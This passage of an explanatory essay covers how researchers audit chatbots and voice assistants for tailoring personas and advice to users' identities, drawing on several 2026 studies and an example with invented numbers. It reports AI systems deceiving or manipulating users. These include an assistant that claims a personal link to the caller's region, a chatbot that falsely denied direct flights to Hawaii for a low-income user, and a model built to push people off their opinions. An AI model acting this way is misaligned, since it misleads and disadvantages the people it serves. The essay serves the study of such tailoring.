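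Some studies include a deliberately wrong profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, compares a matching identity with a mismatched one and with none, to test whether a model responds to the particular identity or to having any personal information. It separately varies the earlier conversation to distinguish the effect of a profile from that of a long chat.

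The auditor then repeats every session many times, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each, without changing anything about the user. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the answer called some product "the best" in only one or two of the three attempts. An auditor who ran one session per profile could easily have mistaken this variation for tailoring.

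The sessions also have to run on the product that customers use. Many researchers prefer the developer interface, or API, which lets a program query the model directly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the product and the API within a third of a second. On average, only 12.0% of the websites that ChatGPT displayed in either version appeared in both. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. But they used fresh, logged-out sessions to keep the comparison clean, and an audit of personas would need accounts with memory and past conversations to detect most tailoring.

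People who don't know which profile was used in each conversation then record any background the AI claimed, the dialect it wrote in, the accent and apparent age of its voice, and what it recommended. Software can do much of this work if the auditor checks a sample by hand. Finally, the auditor runs a statistical test of whether the two sets of conversations differ.

### An example with invented numbers

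Suppose an auditor suspects that a mobile phone company's voice assistant adapts to where callers come from. The numbers in this example are invented. Half the test callers mention living in Glasgow and half mention Bristol. They all ask for a contract with the same amount of data, and the company's coverage and prices are the same in both cities, so their needs are identical.

The auditor plans to compare four outcomes. Testing each at the usual 5% level would give up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1.25% of the time.

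The outcome that matters most is how often the assistant recommends the expensive contract. If it does so for 30% of one group, the auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 40% in the other. That requires

(2.50 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 500 sessions per city.

The value 2.50 corresponds to the stricter 1.25% level. Without the correction, it would be 1.96, and about 350 sessions would be enough. The auditor makes 500 calls from each city, using a new account each time so that no call affects the next.

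| What the assistant did | Glasgow callers | Bristol callers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke with a Scottish accent | 310 (62%) | 20 (4%) | below 0.0001 |
| Claimed a personal link to Scotland | 140 (28%) | 15 (3%) | below 0.0001 |
| Recommended the expensive contract | 190 (38%) | 150 (30%) | 0.008 |
| Used Scots words | 60 (12%) | 40 (8%) | 0.035 |

The differences in accent, claimed background and recommendation pass the test, but the difference in vocabulary does not. It would have passed with no correction, or with the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings rather than the chance of even one. An auditor should therefore choose the correction before seeing the results.

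These results would show that mentioning Glasgow changed both the persona and the advice. The callers were actors who weren't deciding what to buy, so the results would not show that the Scottish persona sold more contracts. They also would not show that anyone at the company intended these changes.

### When an adaptation changes the advice

The difficult part of an audit is telling a useful adjustment from a worse deal. A persona's Scottish accent might be harmless on its own, and so might giving customers different recommendations if they need different things.

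Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, an audit of recommendations for business software and other products. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions while posing as ten kinds of buyer, such as the founder of a one-person company and a vice-president at a large one. They ran each combination ten times, 2,000 runs in all, and measured how much the lists of recommended brands overlapped.

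The baseline was how much the answers changed when the same buyer asked again. With one of the OpenAI settings, two sets of answers to the same buyer had 47% of their brands in common, compared with 35% for answers to different buyers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested on only half as many questions, the figures were 42% and 22%. More than half the brands changed even when the buyer stayed the same, so without the baseline a reader might have attributed all of the turnover to the buyer's identity.

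Market leaders mostly stayed when the buyer changed, while up to 75% of mid-sized brands were replaced. The 75% figure has no baseline of its own, so it includes ordinary random variation. The researchers also work for a vendor with an interest in the subject.

But a founder working alone and a company with thousands of staff should probably buy different software. Jack and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the difference would arguably be failing. Their audit measured how much the advice changed but had no standard for judging whether it got better or worse.

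One solution is to vary a signal that has no bearing on the customer's needs, as with the phone contracts. Another is to have experts judge each recommendation without seeing the persona or the user's identity. If they consistently rate one group's advice as more expensive, less complete or less accurate, the persona's friendly accent doesn't justify the difference. False statements are the easiest to judge. When researchers set the user's class to low, for example, one chatbot went beyond adapting to a budget and denied that direct flights to Hawaii existed.

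What the user asked for matters too. Kantharuban and colleagues contrast a student who says she is Black and wants that taken into account with one who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. The first student might want a chatbot to suggest historically Black universities, but for the second, that suggestion would rest on guesses about her race and her wishes. The researchers argue that the chatbot should tell both students when their stated or presumed race has influenced its suggestions.

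### A large audit of X

The most thorough published audit concerns a social media feed, not a chatbot. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the 2024 American election. GPT-4o operated the accounts as 14 characters drawn from census and political survey data, deciding which posts each character would like and which accounts each would follow.

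Each character had 80 accounts. Twenty were a baseline, and three other groups of 20 each changed one visible signal: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the internet address. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so a character behaved the same way whether it was presented to X as 25 or 55. This separates the platform's reaction to age from its reaction to how people of that age behave, which audits with real users can rarely do.

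The researchers compared the posts in X's algorithmic feed with those in its chronological one. The signals made little difference when averaged over all the characters. Two of 18 effects were significant before correction. Accounts that appeared older got more toxic posts, and those that appeared to be in more urban states got fewer polarising ones. Neither effect was significant after correction.

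The averages may have hidden effects that ran in opposite directions. When Morosini and colleagues looked at each character separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance, and tests of all the characters together rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. They call this analysis exploratory, and with only 20 accounts per group, it isn't possible to tell which of the 26 effects are real. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a birth date when it has little other information about a user.

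The same could happen in an audit of personas. If an assistant sounded younger to young engineers and older to young nurses, an audit that averaged over professions might detect no tailoring to age. Looking for such patterns multiplies the number of tests, and therefore the number of sessions. Morosini and colleagues measured which posts people saw, Jack and colleagues measured brands, and Kantharuban and colleagues measured places. None of these audits recorded whether an AI claimed to share the user's background.

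### Access to prompts, logs and profiles

Outside audits can establish that a system treats two users differently, but usually not how or why. An investigator with inside access could read the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to its model, and might find a line such as "adopt the customer's regional accent". They could also read logs of what the assistant said to millions of real customers, instead of a thousand actors posing as customers. Stored user profiles would show what the system had inferred about each person, and the investigator could use research tools such as probes to look for inferences that the system did not record.

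Each of these records can mislead on its own. A prompt may leave out adaptation that the model learned in training, as the scoring guide for speech models illustrated. And a mechanism included in the design may never have worked. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to accumulate observations about each user and about how the relationship was changing Lita itself. When they compared the chatbot's statements about itself with the logs and source code, they found that two of its three layers of memory had never accumulated anything, because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words.

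The users had not noticed the fault. They rated Lita's memory above the middle of the scale, probably because the third layer, which stored simple facts, worked. They judged what they could observe directly more accurately. Most agreed with Lita's descriptions of its own style, but only one of the nine agreed that it was changing and growing through its conversations. Nine colleagues are too few to draw firm conclusions about users in general, but the case shows why an auditor needs the logs as well as the design. A company's claim that its assistant adapts to nobody, or to everybody, would need the same check.

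Companies rarely grant this kind of access. Users can inspect some of what a chatbot has stored about them, but they don't control most of it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT adds far more to its memory on its own than at users' request.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine ChatGPT more closely in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this designation brings independent audits and gives researchers a right to request data. These duties would not apply to a shop's own voice agent.

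### Watermarks, advertising libraries and bot detection

Most existing detection tools check whether something is synthetic or coordinated. A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in the audio, images or text it produces so that software can recognise them later. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about which tool made or edited it. Either can reveal that a voice is artificial, as long as the generator added one and nobody has removed it. But if a company played each of a thousand callers a different accent, every recording could carry the same valid watermark, which would identify the generator but not why each accent was chosen.

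Advertising libraries, which are public archives of the advertisements on a platform, can help researchers detect tailoring. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to include the main criteria used to target each advertisement, so a researcher could discover that a bank ran the same script with a different presenter for each age group. But the archives don't contain private conversations, so researchers couldn't use them to detect an assistant that adapted during a chat.

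Bot detection looks for automated or coordinated accounts, using signs such as shared internet addresses, posting times and repeated phrases. It can expose a network of fake accounts posing as locals, but it cannot detect when a chatbot that openly presents itself as an AI invents a different childhood for each customer.

Software can recognise AI from its writing very accurately, at least under controlled conditions. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in online groups of three that solved problems, wrote stories or discussed ethical dilemmas. In groups with two humans and one AI, a classifier identified the AI from the conversation 95.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The differences included the agents' more varied vocabulary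 and less frequent use of common function words, such as "the" and "of". The team tested the classifier on groups it had not seen, but the agents in them had the same design as those it was trained on. An agent that copied its partner's writing style might be harder to detect.

### How well people notice

The 786 participants in those groups did hardly better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones. They identified 31.7% of their AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. Participants were suspicious of fast, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, which were poor clues to who was human. They chatted by text and had no warning that an AI might be present, so people who expect one, or who can hear a voice, may do better.

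Recognising that a message targets you is a separate skill, and people can learn it. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed British women aged 18 to 40 ten beauty advertisements from the personality-matched Facebook campaign described earlier. Five were written for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. The women had to decide which advertisements targeted someone with their personality.

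In the first experiment, half of the 284 women first filled in a short questionnaire on extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. This group judged 90% of the advertisements correctly. The other half filled in an unrelated questionnaire about technology and judged 64% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the training mattered. Reading a description of extraversion didn't help, as those participants were correct 72% of the time, compared with 70% for those who read about something irrelevant. Completing the extraversion questionnaire without seeing the result raised accuracy to 83%. Thinking about themselves helped participants, but knowing the advertiser's technique was not enough.

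A tailored persona would probably be harder to detect. The women in these experiments knew that the advertisements targeted personality, and each advertisement was aimed at one of two opposite types. A chatbot might match a user's age, region, job or sense of humour, and the user would have to work out which. The experiments also measured only detection, and a woman who recognises that an advertisement was written for extraverts may still buy the product.

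Platforms that rely on user reports may also miss tailored manipulation, because the people it targets may be less likely to report it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes a survey that used real advertisements from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Voters of the ethnicity that an advertisement targeted were less likely than others to spot misinformation in it or to report it, and more likely to approve of it.

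### Warnings about targeting

If people don't notice tailoring themselves, software could point it out. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, using real political advertisements from Facebook. They recruited people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed each person five advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up that people had to close. The final version of the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

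Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The last column of this table follows from the two before it.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements | Drop caused by the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Only the drop in Study 2b was statistically significant, and barely. Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that the warning had no meaningful effect is a little too strong, because they treated differences of up to 0.126 points as negligible, which is more than half of the advantage the warning was meant to remove. The studies are good evidence that such a pop-up doesn't cancel the benefit of targeting, but it may well remove part of it.

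As in the earlier Facebook campaigns, comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones may exaggerate the benefit of matching, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The team also removed the advertisers' names and pictures, so the studies tested message tailoring rather than personas or warnings about them.

Participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them. An Instagram experiment is consistent with this. In *Balancing perceptions of targeting*, Jansen and Krämer (2023) showed 450 people a political post to test how disclosing the targeting affected them. According to a summary in Jansen's dissertation, the disclosure made people more aware that the post targeted them, and that awareness made them see more benefits in targeting but not worry more about their privacy. But in another of the dissertation's studies,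 people who realised that a politician was targeting them resisted the message more and thought less of its source. This was a correlation, though, and people who already distrusted the politician may have been quicker to suspect targeting.

Telling people how a persona was tailored to them might put them off more than only warning them that it was tailored. Carrella's participants knew that the information about their personality came from questionnaires they had filled in themselves. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Barasz and John in which advertisements became less effective once people learned that the advertiser had used data from other websites or had inferred things they never disclosed. A persona built on a guess about someone's ethnicity would be closer to the advertising experiment than to Carrella's study.

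### The effect of an "AI" label

The most common disclosure, and the one EU law now requires, tells users that they are talking to an AI. In the investment game with cloned voices, this disclosure made no noticeable difference to how many people trusted their partner. In some conversations it may make people less careful, the opposite of what regulators intend.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move each person toward the opposite of their first opinion. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

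Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they assumed that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it, and people who don't produce counterarguments are easier to persuade. The experiments randomised what people believed about their partner, so the label caused the difference. The evidence for Tomaino's explanation is weaker, since people might also have argued less because they assumed that an AI was better informed.

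Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and few people have strong feelings about when to exercise. They might argue back about abortion or immigration even if they knew they were talking to an AI. The model also wasn't set up to resemble anybody. A label could still weaken a tailored persona, because a user who knows that it is software has reason to doubt its claim that, for example, it grew up in Glasgow, even if the user argues with it less. Which effect is larger would depend on how much of the persuasion came from the persona rather than the arguments. An experiment could test this by giving people the same tailored chatbot with no label, with an AI label, or with a notice that the company chose its accent and life story to match theirs.
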